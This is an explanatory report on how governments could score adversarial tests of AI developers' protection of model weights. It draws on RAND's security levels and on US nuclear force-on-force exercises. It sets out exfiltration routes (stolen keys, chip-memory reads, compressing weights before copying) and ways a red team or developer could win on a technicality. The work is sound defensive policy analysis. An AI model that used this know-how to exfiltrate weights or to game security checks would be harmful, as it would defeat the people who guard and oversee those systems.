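# Pass-fail criteria for government adversarial tests of AI model weight protection

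## What such a test examines and what a pass has to mean

In a government adversarial test of model weight protection, government employees or contractors carry out an authorised attack on an AI developer. They try to steal the weights of one of its models, which are the numbers that make up the model. They may target the network, the building or the staff, within limits that the government sets in advance. The government then uses pass-fail criteria to judge whether the defences were good enough. The same attack can result in a pass or a fail, depending on what the criteria count as theft.

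### What the attacker is after

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A developer feeds enormous amounts of text and other data through a large network of simple calculations and adjusts the numbers until the network gives useful answers. Nearly everything the trained model can do is in those numbers, so anyone who has them and the software to run them has the model.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the high cost of training it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The thief still needs hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network, which RAND thinks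 a thief might infer from the weights themselves. The stolen copy then runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

The weights are files. For a frontier model, one that matches or beats the best of its time, they run to terabytes, and the developer needs them in several places. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research on trained models, the company's own internal use, the service that answers customers' requests, and the premises of any outside organisation that runs the model. An attacker needs only the worst-guarded copy, so a red team that attacks only the best-guarded one will learn little about how safe the others are.

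Stealing model weights usually means exfiltrating them, or moving a copy out of the defender's control. Unlike a theft of plutonium, this leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. An administrator can reset a stolen password, but the developer cannot change the weights in someone else's copy, and a thief who returns one copy may have another. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern models from Meta and Mistral.

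To pass, a developer must stop intruders before they take the weights, because repairs made after a theft protect only the next model. This is stricter than a standard that works tolerably well elsewhere in corporate security, where a firm can claim success if it finds an intruder after a week, removes them and repairs the damage.

A developer could pass a weight-theft test and still lose much of its lead through distillation or leaked research ideas. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which requires no copy of the weights file. In September 2026, US agencies warned that six China-based firms had used it to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Research ideas can leak even more easily. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic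 Insights* notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away.

### Who might steal it

RAND sorts attackers by skill and resources into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3 should be able to stop attackers at OC3 and below.

| Levels | Attackers | What the security level means | Testing that RAND adds at this level |
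|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | Amateurs; untargeted mass attacks | Can likely stop them | Internal reviews |
| OC2 / SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Can likely stop most of them | Mandatory external reviews; rewards for reported flaws |
| OC3 / SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Can likely stop them | Well-funded elite outside team with access to designs and code; insider scenarios |
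| OC4 / SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Can likely stop most of these operations | Actual attempts to exfiltrate weights; experience with intelligence agencies |
| OC5 / SL5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | Could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations | Active search for crucial unknown flaws |

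The qualifiers in the third column are RAND's own, and they express less confidence towards the bottom. Saying "this developer is at SL4" is therefore a claim about how likely its defenses are to hold. A government that wants a test result to support that claim needs a pass criterion that addresses that probability. A single unsuccessful attack is only weak evidence of it.

Below each definition, RAND gives a benchmark, a list of safeguards that a developer at that level would probably need. RAND presents the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and the experts it interviewed agreed much less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. (RAND itself judged SL5 out of reach in 2024.) When specialists disagree this much about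 what works, an attack at least produces evidence that checking the list can't.

The scale is also out of date in one respect, because AI models have become strong hackers since RAND's experts estimated what each class of attacker could do in 2024. RAND warned then that the estimates might change substantially. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, Kovacs (2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a practice network for attackers. A mediocre gang with such a model may belong higher on the scale than its own skills would place it.

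### The kinds of test

A red team consists of the people or AI agents who play the attacker in an authorised test. They work from a scenario that sets whom they imitate, where they start and what help they have, such as a bribed engineer with a valid login. In an audit, inspectors check that promised safeguards exist, whereas a red team tests whether those safeguards work together on a particular occasion.

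Two established tests come closest to what a government would need here. In a force-on-force exercise, a mock adversary force stages an armed attack on a nuclear site and the guards try to stop it. In a threat-led penetration test, a red team covertly attacks a financial firm's live systems, using the methods of real attackers, while an authority oversees the test.

### What goes into a criterion

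In a hypothetical test, a red team imitating a criminal gang breaks into a developer's network and, three weeks later, reaches a server holding a two-terabyte weights file. It starts copying the file out at 100 megabytes a second, fast enough to copy all of it in about five and a half hours. After ninety minutes an alarm goes off, and the security staff immediately cut the connection. The red team has 540 gigabytes, or 27% of the file. Whether the developer passed depends largely on the test's rules.

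Whether the developer passed depends first on the loss condition, the event that counts as success for the red team and failure for the defender. The developer failed before the copying began if reaching the weights is enough, but passed with four hours to spare if the red team had to get a complete copy out. A rule could also set a volume somewhere in between, but that threshold would need to be justified. If the red team could also write to the server, it might have altered the weights without taking anything. RAND's study covers only theft, so its security levels don't cover tampering, and a government concerned about tampering needs a separate condition for it.

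The result also depends on when the clock starts and what stops it. The developer took ninety minutes to respond, measured from the first byte copied, but more than three weeks, measured from the break-in. An alarm alone doesn't interrupt the copying. That takes containment, the defender's action that stops an attack already under way, which in this case meant cutting the connection. Under a rule that required only detection within two hours, the developer would have passed even if the staff had seen the alarm and done nothing.

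A developer that had blocked the gang at the first login would have done much better than this one, which let it make progress for three weeks, but a bare pass for both hides the difference. The government could instead give partial credit by scoring each stage of the attack chain, the ordered steps from first entry to final objective. RAND does something like this when it rates methods of attack, counting an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even when it doesn't give full access to them. That standard makes sense for ranking threats, but it looks far too strict as a rule for failing developers, since a capable red team will nearly always get something useful.

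The verdict can be one word, a grade, or a list of weaknesses with no overall mark, and nuclear and financial regulators have made different choices. It also needs an indeterminate category in case the test itself goes wrong. If the red team's own equipment had failed after ninety minutes, the copying would have stopped at the same 27%, but the developer would have deserved no credit for it.

The last thing to settle is the claim that the verdict is meant to support. A finding that the red team didn't get a full copy out in March describes one exercise. It doesn't show that the developer can stop OC3 attackers, who include both crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, because the invented scenario had no insider. RAND stresses that strength against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. If the government wants to make the broader claim, it has to choose scenarios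 and a loss condition that can test it before the exercise begins.

### Where governments stand

As of early December 2026, no government has publicly reported attacking an AI developer to test how well it protects its model weights, though governments do test the models themselves.

In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. It also ordered a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly creates no power to require licences. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that the White House had completed the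 framework. A separate taskforce, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, brings together more than ten agencies to test models for national security risks. The British cyber range is a similar kind of test. These tests measure what a model could do to someone else's network, not how hard the model would be to steal, which matters more the better the model scores.

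The nearest thing to an official plan for attacking developers is a clause in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In June it gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure the most advanced AI. Those partnerships "may include" joint AI red-team exercises, but the memorandum has no rule for scoring them. It also doesn't make clear what kind of exercise it means. AI companies often use "red-teaming" for trying to make a model misbehave, while security specialists use it for breaking in. The clause also lists staff vetting and data centre security, among other items, which suggests the second meaning but doesn't settle it.

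Such a test may exist out of public view. The same memorandum orders a classified annex, and agencies may also classify the methods it requests for testing high-security AI systems. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework for testing models was still unpublished in mid-October. The absence of a public test is therefore weak evidence that no test has happened.

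Lawmakers have mostly asked for safeguards and documentation. An Illinois act that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires large frontier developers to protect weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a testable claim, because signatories must specify which attackers their security is meant to stop. None of the three requires developers to undergo a government adversarial test with a pass mark.

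US defence legislation follows a similar pattern. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered guidance on defending AI against theft by nation-state adversaries (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*). Another section gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a framework for assessing the AI models it buys or builds. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the framework must include testing procedures and security requirements, so it could conceivably include a scored attack.

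The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would require the Pentagon's frontier AI contractors to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It lists unauthorised access to weights and exfiltration of weights in the same clause, and applies the same deadline to both and to corruption of training data or saved versions of a model. This is sensible for a reporting duty, since the government wants to hear early. If a test's loss condition also treated access and exfiltration alike, a red team would win by gaining any unauthorised access to the weights, even if it did not exfiltrate them.

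The clearest proposal for a government attack test comes from Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of seven US compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They sketch three regimes for AI developers. In the strictest, Congress would pass a law, a new institute in the Commerce Department would enforce it, and the checks would include independent government penetration testing. The other two rely on vulnerability scans and outside auditors. Mitch and colleagues expect the strictest regime to protect best against nation-states and to cost the industry the most. Its penalties range from corrective plans to suspension of operations, and if a failed test could lead to suspension, developers would have good reason to dispute the exact wording of the pass criterion. However, the study's outline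 of the regime covers the penetration test in a single line and includes no pass mark.

The political case for government involvement has grown since then. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. Their argument supports having someone set the standard but leaves open how to score a test against it.

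The scoring rules that regulators have actually used come from outside AI, chiefly from the US nuclear regulator and the authorities that supervise banks. Any rule for AI developers that draws on their practice is an inference. Guards at a reactor succeed if they keep attackers from wrecking the equipment, and a bank can often restore its systems after a disruption. Model weights differ from what either protects because an intruder can take a complete copy and leave the original in place.

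## How nuclear force-on-force exercises decide who won

About once every three years, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends a mock adversary force to attack each of the country's nuclear power plants. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains that both sides use simulated weapons, and that the plant's normal guards stay out of the exercise so they can keep protecting the real site. The result depends on what happens to the equipment on a short list that the plant's owner drew up beforehand. The NRC has had to decide what counts as losing and what to do when an exercise goes wrong, and a government testing an AI developer would have to decide both things too.

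### How a plant builds its target sets

The list is called a target set, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose joint loss would probably lead to severe damage to the reactor core, or drain the pool that cools spent fuel. The definition in the NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025) includes the phrase "barring extraordinary actions by plant operators", so a plant can't avoid a loss by arguing that such actions might have prevented the damage. A plant normally has several target sets because different combinations of losses can cause this damage. The attackers need to destroy everything in just one set, so the guards need to save at least one item in every set.

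Federal regulations don't define target sets or prescribe how to find them. They require the licensee, the company that holds the operating licence, to document and maintain its own process, according to the NRC's *Crediting Options for Operator Actions and Law Enforcement Response* (2019). *Safeguards Performance Assessment Program* (2000), a draft from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed using a panel of experts in security, plant design and operations, some of whom should be able to see the plant as an attacker would. The panel first identifies the radioactive material that could cause a dangerous release, then the barriers that hold it in, and then every pump, tank and power supply that keeps those barriers intact. Finally, it works out which combinations of losses would be enough to cause such a release. It can do this with a fault tree, a diagram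 that shows how individual failures combine through "and" and "or".

Much of the work is tracing what each item depends on. NEI gives the example of an emergency diesel generator, which attackers could destroy directly or disable by cutting off its cooling water, fuel, control wiring or exhaust. In another NEI example, four systems can each supply water to the core and attackers can disable each one in five ways, so there are 625 ways to disable all four. A plant can shorten the list by merging items in the same room.

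Dependencies matter because they can create smaller target sets. In a hypothetical reactor, any one of three pumps, A, B and C, can keep the core cool. A and B run on electricity, and C has its own diesel engine. If A and B have separate power supplies, the three pumps form a target set. If A and B share a switchboard, attackers need to destroy only the switchboard and C, so the plant has a second, smaller target set. If a panel missed the switchboard, the guards would defend the wrong rooms, and an exercise based on the panel's list might never reveal the mistake.

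Operator actions can also belong to a target set, such as starting a backup pump by hand. Under the guidance that the NRC described in 2019, a plant could count an action only if it met six conditions:

- the operators have enough time;
- conditions in the area let them get there;
- the attackers can't interfere;
- the equipment is ready to use;
- there is an approved procedure;
- the staff have trained on that procedure in similar conditions.

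These conditions are strict because attackers have to eliminate every item in a target set, so a licensee that adds doubtful items makes the exercise easier to pass. In 2019 some NRC staff objected on these grounds to an industry proposal to let plants count more operator actions late in an attack, after police had arrived. They feared that licensees could effectively eliminate target sets by counting actions that operators might never perform.

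The list also limits what the attackers do. After the Fukushima accident, US plants bought portable pumps and generators for use in extreme natural disasters. As of 2019, the NRC did not target this equipment in exercises unless the plant had put it in a target set. It reasoned that real attackers would concentrate their limited resources on the plant itself. This is plausible, but it means that exercises provide little evidence about equipment that isn't on the list. The NRC therefore reviews the lists separately. It completed 22 of these reviews at power plants in 2025 and recorded no findings.

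### From target set to attack plan

The inspectors choose which target set to attack. According to an NRC background paper on the programme, they work on site for two weeks. In the first week, they tour the plant, study its written defence plan and run tabletop drills, talking through attacks on a model or map. They look for weak points and write a scenario based on them, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. The scenario has to stay within the design basis threat, the official description of the attacker that the plant must be able to defeat.

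The mock adversary force then turns the scenario into a detailed mission and rehearses it. The licensee receives the approved mission plan and uses it to prepare the event schedule and the instructions for the controllers who run the exercise. It can object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. Some of the licensee's staff therefore know the attack plan about two weeks ahead, and the exercise is a useful test only if they keep the plan from the guards.

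The mock attack force attacks during its second week on site. At a reactor, it tries to reach and simulate destroying enough safety equipment that the loss would damage the core or the spent fuel pool. Killing guards or breaking into a building doesn't win the exercise unless it leads to the loss of that equipment.

The industry has a large role in testing its own security. NEI manages one of the two mock adversary forces used at power plants, and two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, manage the other. US law requires the NRC to limit conflicts of interest, so its inspectors and the military advisers oversee the teams. In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved a larger role for licensees in writing scenarios (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). Under the staff proposal they approved, the NRC would still pick the target sets, the routes of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and would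 have to approve the finished scenario. The NRC would therefore keep the most important choices, at least until the current three-year cycle ends in 2028. After that, it plans to observe a single exercise that the licensee conducts.

The choice of target sets can also depend on how long the reactor would survive their loss. In 2019 NRC staff proposed that exercises skip target sets whose loss would take a long time to damage the core, because they assumed police would arrive and help operators intervene. The proposed cut-off was six hours for plants that police could reach within two hours, and eight hours for the rest. Inspectors would still review the skipped sets on paper. The staff acknowledged that plants had no standard method for calculating these times.

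### Who rules, and on what

The NRC's inspectors decide the result. According to the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), how an exercise is labeled depends on whether the inspection team leader can reliably determine its outcome. The licensee holds its own critique afterwards, which the inspectors also assess, but the critique doesn't decide the result.

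The NRC used four labels for exercises in 2025. In an effective exercise, the guards successfully carry out the approved defence plan. In a marginal one, they lose part of a target set but prevent the loss of all of it. An exercise is ineffective if the licensee did not show that it could carry out its plan effectively. That definition is vague, but because "marginal" covers partial losses, "ineffective" must mean the loss of a whole target set. The procedure that replaced the 2025 one in January 2026 makes this explicit. An exercise is indeterminate if an anomaly skewed the result so badly that nobody can tell who would have won.

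The hypothetical reactor can produce all four. Its target set is pumps A, B and C, each in its own room with its own power supply.

| What happens | Pumps lost | Label in 2025 | Label from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards stop the attackers at the door of the building | None | Effective | Effective |
| Attackers "destroy" A and B, and guards stop them on the way to C | Two of three | Marginal | Apparently effective, with any failings assessed separately |
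| Attackers "destroy" A, B and C | All three | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| A controller mistakenly tells half the guards that the exercise is over, and the attackers "destroy" A, B and C | All three | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

In the last two rows, the attackers reach the same pumps, but only one result is evidence about the guards. The second row shows the main change in the rules. The NRC added criteria for marginal performance in 2012 and dropped them when it rewrote the procedure in September 2025. The new procedure, in force since January 2026, has only three outcomes, and an exercise is ineffective only if the attackers destroy or compromise every component of the chosen set. It has no explicit rule for a partial loss, but the loss of two pumps now seems to fall under its provision for effective exercises with deficiencies.

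This is defensible for a reactor, because one working pump keeps the core cool and the public is no worse off that night than if all three had survived. NEI took the same view in 2000, when it wrote that a plant that lost five of six components would still have protected the public. The approach may also be good tactics, since outnumbered guards can give up two rooms and concentrate on the third. However, the label no longer distinguishes a defence that stopped the attackers at the door from one that stopped them at the last pump. The old "marginal" label was also fairly crude, because it covered the loss of either one pump or two.

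The labels may not last. The commissioners decided in April 2026 that exercise outcomes should focus on learning and correcting weaknesses, but the NRC's inspection manual still listed the three-outcome procedure at the end of August (NRC, 2026).

### When the exercise itself goes wrong

Mistakes by the people running an exercise can make it indeterminate. Controllers may give wrong instructions or lose track of who is supposed to be dead. Other anomalies arise because some tactics are hard to simulate fairly. The NRC singles out the use of "unattended openings", narrow passages that cross a security boundary. The industry told the NRC that tactics of this kind had led to indeterminate results, and the NRC now plans to assess them by other means.

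The NRC can rule an exercise indeterminate even when the guards defeat the attackers, if they use methods that the plant's defence plan did not anticipate or that their training did not cover. Suppose a guard at the invented reactor leaves an assigned post on a hunch and happens to meet the attackers outside pump C. The pump survives, but the exercise was meant to show that the plan works, and another guard might stay at the post. This rule denies the plant credit for luck, but it could also deny credit for good judgement, and the two are not always easy to tell apart.

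An indeterminate result doesn't let the plant off. Under the NRC procedure it always leads to some kind of follow-up, which depends on how much the inspectors learned:

- If they got no usable observations, the NRC runs another exercise.
- If they got usable observations but saw several problems among the guards or serious problems with the controllers, they watch an exercise that the licensee runs itself.
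- If the problems were more limited, they review what the licensee has done to correct them.

An ineffective exercise always leads to both a new NRC exercise and a review of the corrections, so a plant that loses has a reason to argue that the exercise was unfair. The inspection team leader makes the decision, which limits how far that argument can go but also makes the result depend on one official's judgement.

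### The results for 2025

The NRC carried out 18 inspections in 2025, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel facility. Each was supposed to include two exercises. Two exercises were cancelled because of bad weather and a third because government funding lapsed, which left 33.

| Outcome | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Effective | 30 |
| Marginal | 1 |
| Ineffective | 2 |
| Indeterminate | 0 |
| Total conducted | 33 |
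| Cancelled | 3 |

The guards therefore won outright in 91% of the exercises. Under the three-outcome procedure, the marginal exercise would probably have counted as effective, making the success rate 94%. If the NRC instead failed a plant for losing any part of a target set, there would have been three failures rather than two. The choice of rule makes little difference to these totals because partial losses were rare, but it could matter much more in a field where attackers often get part of what they want.

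Complete failures have been uncommon for years. The NRC counted eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, between zero and two each year, and rated every one a finding of very low security significance. These results don't measure a plant's chance of defeating a real attack, because the guards know roughly when the exercise will take place and the attackers are no stronger than the design basis threat allows. The better argument for the exercises is that, according to the NRC, they continue to expose weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in security plans, even at plants that have been through many earlier exercises.

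None of the 33 exercises was indeterminate, which suggests that inspectors weren't using the category to avoid awkward verdicts that year. But the NRC keeps the details of individual exercises secret, so outsiders can't check how it handled close cases.

### Sabotage and theft

Reactor exercises test for sabotage. The attackers don't need to carry anything away or even escape, because the destruction itself causes the harm. Theft is a separate danger at two fuel facilities the NRC also regulates, BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee. Both make fuel for government reactors and hold material that could be used in weapons. Under the design basis threats in 10 CFR 73.1, power plants and these two facilities all have to defend against sabotage, and the two facilities also have to defend against the theft or diversion of a "formula quantity" of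 material.

The formula quantity is a legal threshold. It applies to strategic special nuclear material, which means plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%. The definition in 10 CFR 73.2, which FindLaw reproduces, sets the threshold at 5,000 grams or more, computed as follows:

grams = (grams contained U-235) + 2.5 × (grams U-233 + grams plutonium)

A gram of plutonium thus counts as much as 2.5 grams of uranium-235. Two kilograms of plutonium reach the threshold exactly (2,000 × 2.5 = 5,000), as do five kilograms of uranium-235. So does a mixture of 3,000 grams of uranium-235 and 800 grams of plutonium (3,000 + 800 × 2.5 = 5,000). Only the uranium-235 contained in uranium counts, so ten kilograms of uranium just meet the threshold if enriched to 50% but fall short at 40%.

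The formula turns different kinds of loss into a single number that a regulator can compare with a fixed limit. The limit determines which facilities must prepare for theft and how large a theft they must be able to prevent, but it may not determine who wins an exercise. The NRC says its process at fuel facilities is similar to the one at reactors, but the inspection procedure is not public. Attackers who escaped with 4,900 grams would have stolen less than the design basis threat describes, and it is unclear whether the NRC would treat that as a successful defence.

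The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Force-on-Force Security Inspections of Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2018) reported that inspectors made a separate visit to analyse the targets before they planned the mock attack. Many of the people interviewed for the audit thought the extra trip was unnecessary, though they did not object to the analysis itself. Guards from Department of Energy sites volunteered to play the attackers, and they presumably knew a good deal about protecting nuclear material.

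Theft also gives the defenders a second chance, because the thieves have to get out with the material. Guards who fail to keep them from the vault may still catch them at the fence, whereas a sabotage team has finished once it destroys the last pump.

### What carries over to model weights

Of the NRC's practices, the target set seems to carry over best, as a way to specify what an AI developer must not lose. Before a test, the government and the developer could agree on a list of every place that holds a complete copy of the weights and what a thief would need from each. An unencrypted copy on a server that answers customers' requests would be a target set with one item. An encrypted backup would be a set of two, the file and its decryption key.

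By the same logic, adding a fourth independent pump to a reactor with three makes it safer, but adding a fourth copy of a model's weights makes them easier to steal, because each complete copy creates a new target set. A red team that follows the list of copies won't test one that isn't on it, so the government would have to check the list, as the NRC does with target sets.

The NRC's conditions for counting operator actions would also be useful in tests of weight protection. A developer might argue that its staff would have cut the connection before the intruder finished copying the weights. The government should count this claim only if there is evidence that the staff had enough time, could still reach the controls, had practised cutting the connection, and could have done so without the intruder stopping them.

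Counting a partial loss as a success for the defenders is much harder to justify for data than for equipment. If attackers wreck two of a plant's three pumps, the plant can repair them, and the next attackers face three working pumps again. But a thief who copies two thirds of an unencrypted weights file needs only the last third next time. Encryption can make the loss repairable, but only if the thief didn't get the key and the developer notices the theft. The developer can then encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy the old one, which leaves the stolen file useless as long as the encryption holds.

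The developer would also have less time than a reactor operator to prevent harm after a loss. A reactor may take hours to suffer damage after it loses a target set, and operators or police might still prevent it. The NRC nonetheless treats losing the set as the damage itself, which is a cautious simplification. Treating the theft of weights the same way would be close to literally accurate, because nobody can take them back.

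A government could borrow the idea of the formula quantity by setting a legal threshold for how much data a red team must remove and giving some files more weight than others. But the 5,000 grams and the factor of 2.5 would not help it choose the numbers. To do that, it would first need evidence about what a thief could do with part of a model.

The indeterminate category needs the least adaptation, since a cyber exercise can also be spoiled when someone warns the defenders or an official stops the attack to protect customers. The government could list such causes in advance, name the person who decides whether one of them spoiled the result, and require a follow-up each time. It would also have to decide how to score a test in which an engineer unplugs a server on a hunch. Under the NRC's approach that might not earn a pass, because the developer couldn't count on it happening again. Unlike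 in a nuclear exercise, the red team can actually copy a dummy file the same size as the weights, which leaves less to simulate and less for the two sides to dispute afterwards.

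## Defining the loss: reaching the weights, copying part of them, or removing them all

A red team can copy a dummy file the size of a model's weights, but the government still has to decide how much copying counts as a defeat. It could draw the line at any of four points, which run from the strictest for the developer to the most lenient:

- an access rule, under which the developer fails once the red team reaches a system that holds the weights;
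- a reading rule, under which it fails once the red team can read the weights unencrypted;
- a volume rule, under which it fails once the red team removes a set amount of weight data;
- a complete-copy rule, under which it fails once the red team removes everything it would need to run the model.

None of these has a public track record in tests of AI developers, so the case for each is inferred from security research and from how the NRC scores its exercises. They cover only weight theft, not distillation or leaked research ideas.

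### What a thief needs to run the model

The complete-copy rule needs a definition of "everything", and a target set can supply one. To run a stolen model, a thief needs the weights in readable form, the architecture, and code that loads the weights and does the calculations in the right order. There are two ways to get readable weights, so the full requirement is:

usable model = architecture and code + (unencrypted weights, or encrypted weights and their key)

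An encrypted file looks like random noise to anyone without the key. RAND's safeguards for SL2 include 256-bit encryption, which allows about 10^77 possible keys, far too many for any computer to try. A red team that takes a terabyte of encrypted weights without the key has therefore not yet stolen a model. But the key is only 32 bytes long, so someone could carry it out of the building on a scrap of paper, and no practical limit on the volume of outgoing data would stop them from sending it out.

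An attacker who doesn't have the decryption key may still be able to steal the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a task force of AI security specialists, points out that data has to be unencrypted while a chip computes with it, so an attacker who can read the chip's memory at that moment gets the weights. Some chips can block the rest of the machine from accessing their memory, but the task force sees gaps in current commercial products. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, this protection depends on the server's main processor, and chip makers' threat models leave out physical attacks.

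A hypothetical developer with four copies of the same model would have five target sets, leaving aside the architecture and code for the moment.

| Copy | What the thief has to take |
|---|---|
| Encrypted backup | The file and key A |
| Server that answers customers, encrypted on disk and unencrypted in chip memory | Either the contents of memory, or the file and key A |
| Encrypted drive on its way to another data centre | The drive and key B |
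| Unencrypted file on a researcher's laptop | The file |

Both encrypted files depend on Key A, much as two reactor pumps can depend on one switchboard. Once the red team has the key, either file is enough to complete a set. The laptop copy is the easiest to steal, though it may look the least important. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said that AI developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

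The sets also change with the system's design. Under RAND's SL4 safeguards, trusted hardware would generate the key and never release it. The sets that include a key would then largely disappear, and the chip's memory would become the main target. The government would have to revise the list whenever the developer made a change like this.

It is harder to decide whether the architecture and code belong in every set. A thief needs them, but RAND considers the architecture harder to secure than the weights. It is small enough for an engineer to remember, many employees have to know it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights. If a developer could pass by protecting its code even though readable weights were stolen, it would get credit for an obstacle that might not stop the thief. Some NRC staff objected to counting doubtful operator actions in reactor target sets for much the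 same reason. It seems safer to assume that the thief already has the architecture and code, unless the developer can show that the model won't run without something hard to replace.

### How each rule can go wrong

The access rule makes sense if reaching the weights almost guarantees their loss. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), copying even terabytes of weights would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access to the files. But much of a good defence only starts to work after an attacker has reached the weights. RAND's SL3 safeguards include software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them, and SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. A developer would get no credit for these safeguards under an access rule.

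The access rule also works badly in a scenario with a corrupt insider, because the insider may already have access to the weights, and the developer could then fail before the exercise began. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories doesn't require direct read access to a frontier model's full weights. Developers can therefore limit such access to a small group of employees, but at least one person must have it.

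A reading rule covers the theft of keys and attacks on memory, and it doesn't penalise a developer when an intruder gets only an encrypted file. However, it ignores the controls that stop readable data from leaving. For example, RAND suggests an isolated computer or network where engineers can work freely with the weights, in a room that nobody may bring storage devices into or out of. A red team posing as one of those engineers would win immediately, although it might never get the weights out of the room.

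A reading rule also needs a threshold for how much the red team must read. One weight is useless by itself, but RAND warns that code which can read a single weight by its position can extract all of them if run enough times. The government could pick 10,000 positions at random, ask the red team to report the values there, and have the developer check them. Correct values would be strong evidence that the team could read the whole file. At two bytes per weight, they would take up 20 kilobytes, which is too little to help a thief.

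The volume rule counts a large partial theft as a loss but still credits the developer for stopping a small one. It also means the government doesn't have to work out exactly how the attack succeeded. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of anything.

The number of bytes stolen is a crude measure of harm, though. A stolen key adds almost nothing to the total, and a gigabyte of activity logs adds as much as a gigabyte of weights. The rule should therefore count only weight data that the red team can read, including encrypted weights if it has obtained the key.

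The complete-copy rule most closely matches the harm that the defence exists to prevent. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a similar rule in their mathematical model, where an attack fails if the defender detects it before the attacker has extracted the whole model. They assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. But using the complete-copy rule as a pass mark would let a developer pass after losing 99% of the file, and would make the result depend heavily on when the test happened to end.

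If the thief has shrunk the model, it is also unclear what counts as a complete copy. The government could count a stolen copy as complete only if it runs and reaches a stated share of the original's score on certain tests, but the two sides might then argue about the tests.

Each rule also leaves room for someone to satisfy its wording and defeat its purpose.

| Rule | How a red team could win on a technicality | How a developer could pass on a technicality |
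|---|---|---|
| Access | Log in to a weights server with an account that can't open the file | Keep the file on a separate storage machine and argue that the breached server "holds" nothing |
| Reading | Read one weight | Encrypt the file, leave the key beside it, and argue that the team never decrypted anything |
| Volume | Copy the same gigabyte a hundred times | Count each week or each exit separately |
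| Complete copy | Remove a version so compressed that it barely works | Keep one small, replaceable file somewhere else |

Of the four rules, the volume rule looks the most useful as a pass mark, because careful counting can deal with most of its faults. The access and reading rules have more basic faults, since both ignore defences that may well prevent the theft. The main difficulty with a volume rule is choosing the limit.

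### How much of the file is enough

The size of a weights file depends on how many parameters the model has (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and how precisely the file records each one:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits. Rounding the parameters so that they need fewer bits is called quantisation. At 4 bits, each parameter can take only 16 values.

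This could change the result for the hypothetical gang that got 540 gigabytes out before the developer cut the connection. If the gang was copying the original two-terabyte file, it has 27% of the model. If it first rounded the weights to 4 bits, shrinking the model to 500 gigabytes, it has the whole model. The developer would pass in both cases if the threshold were set at the original file size.

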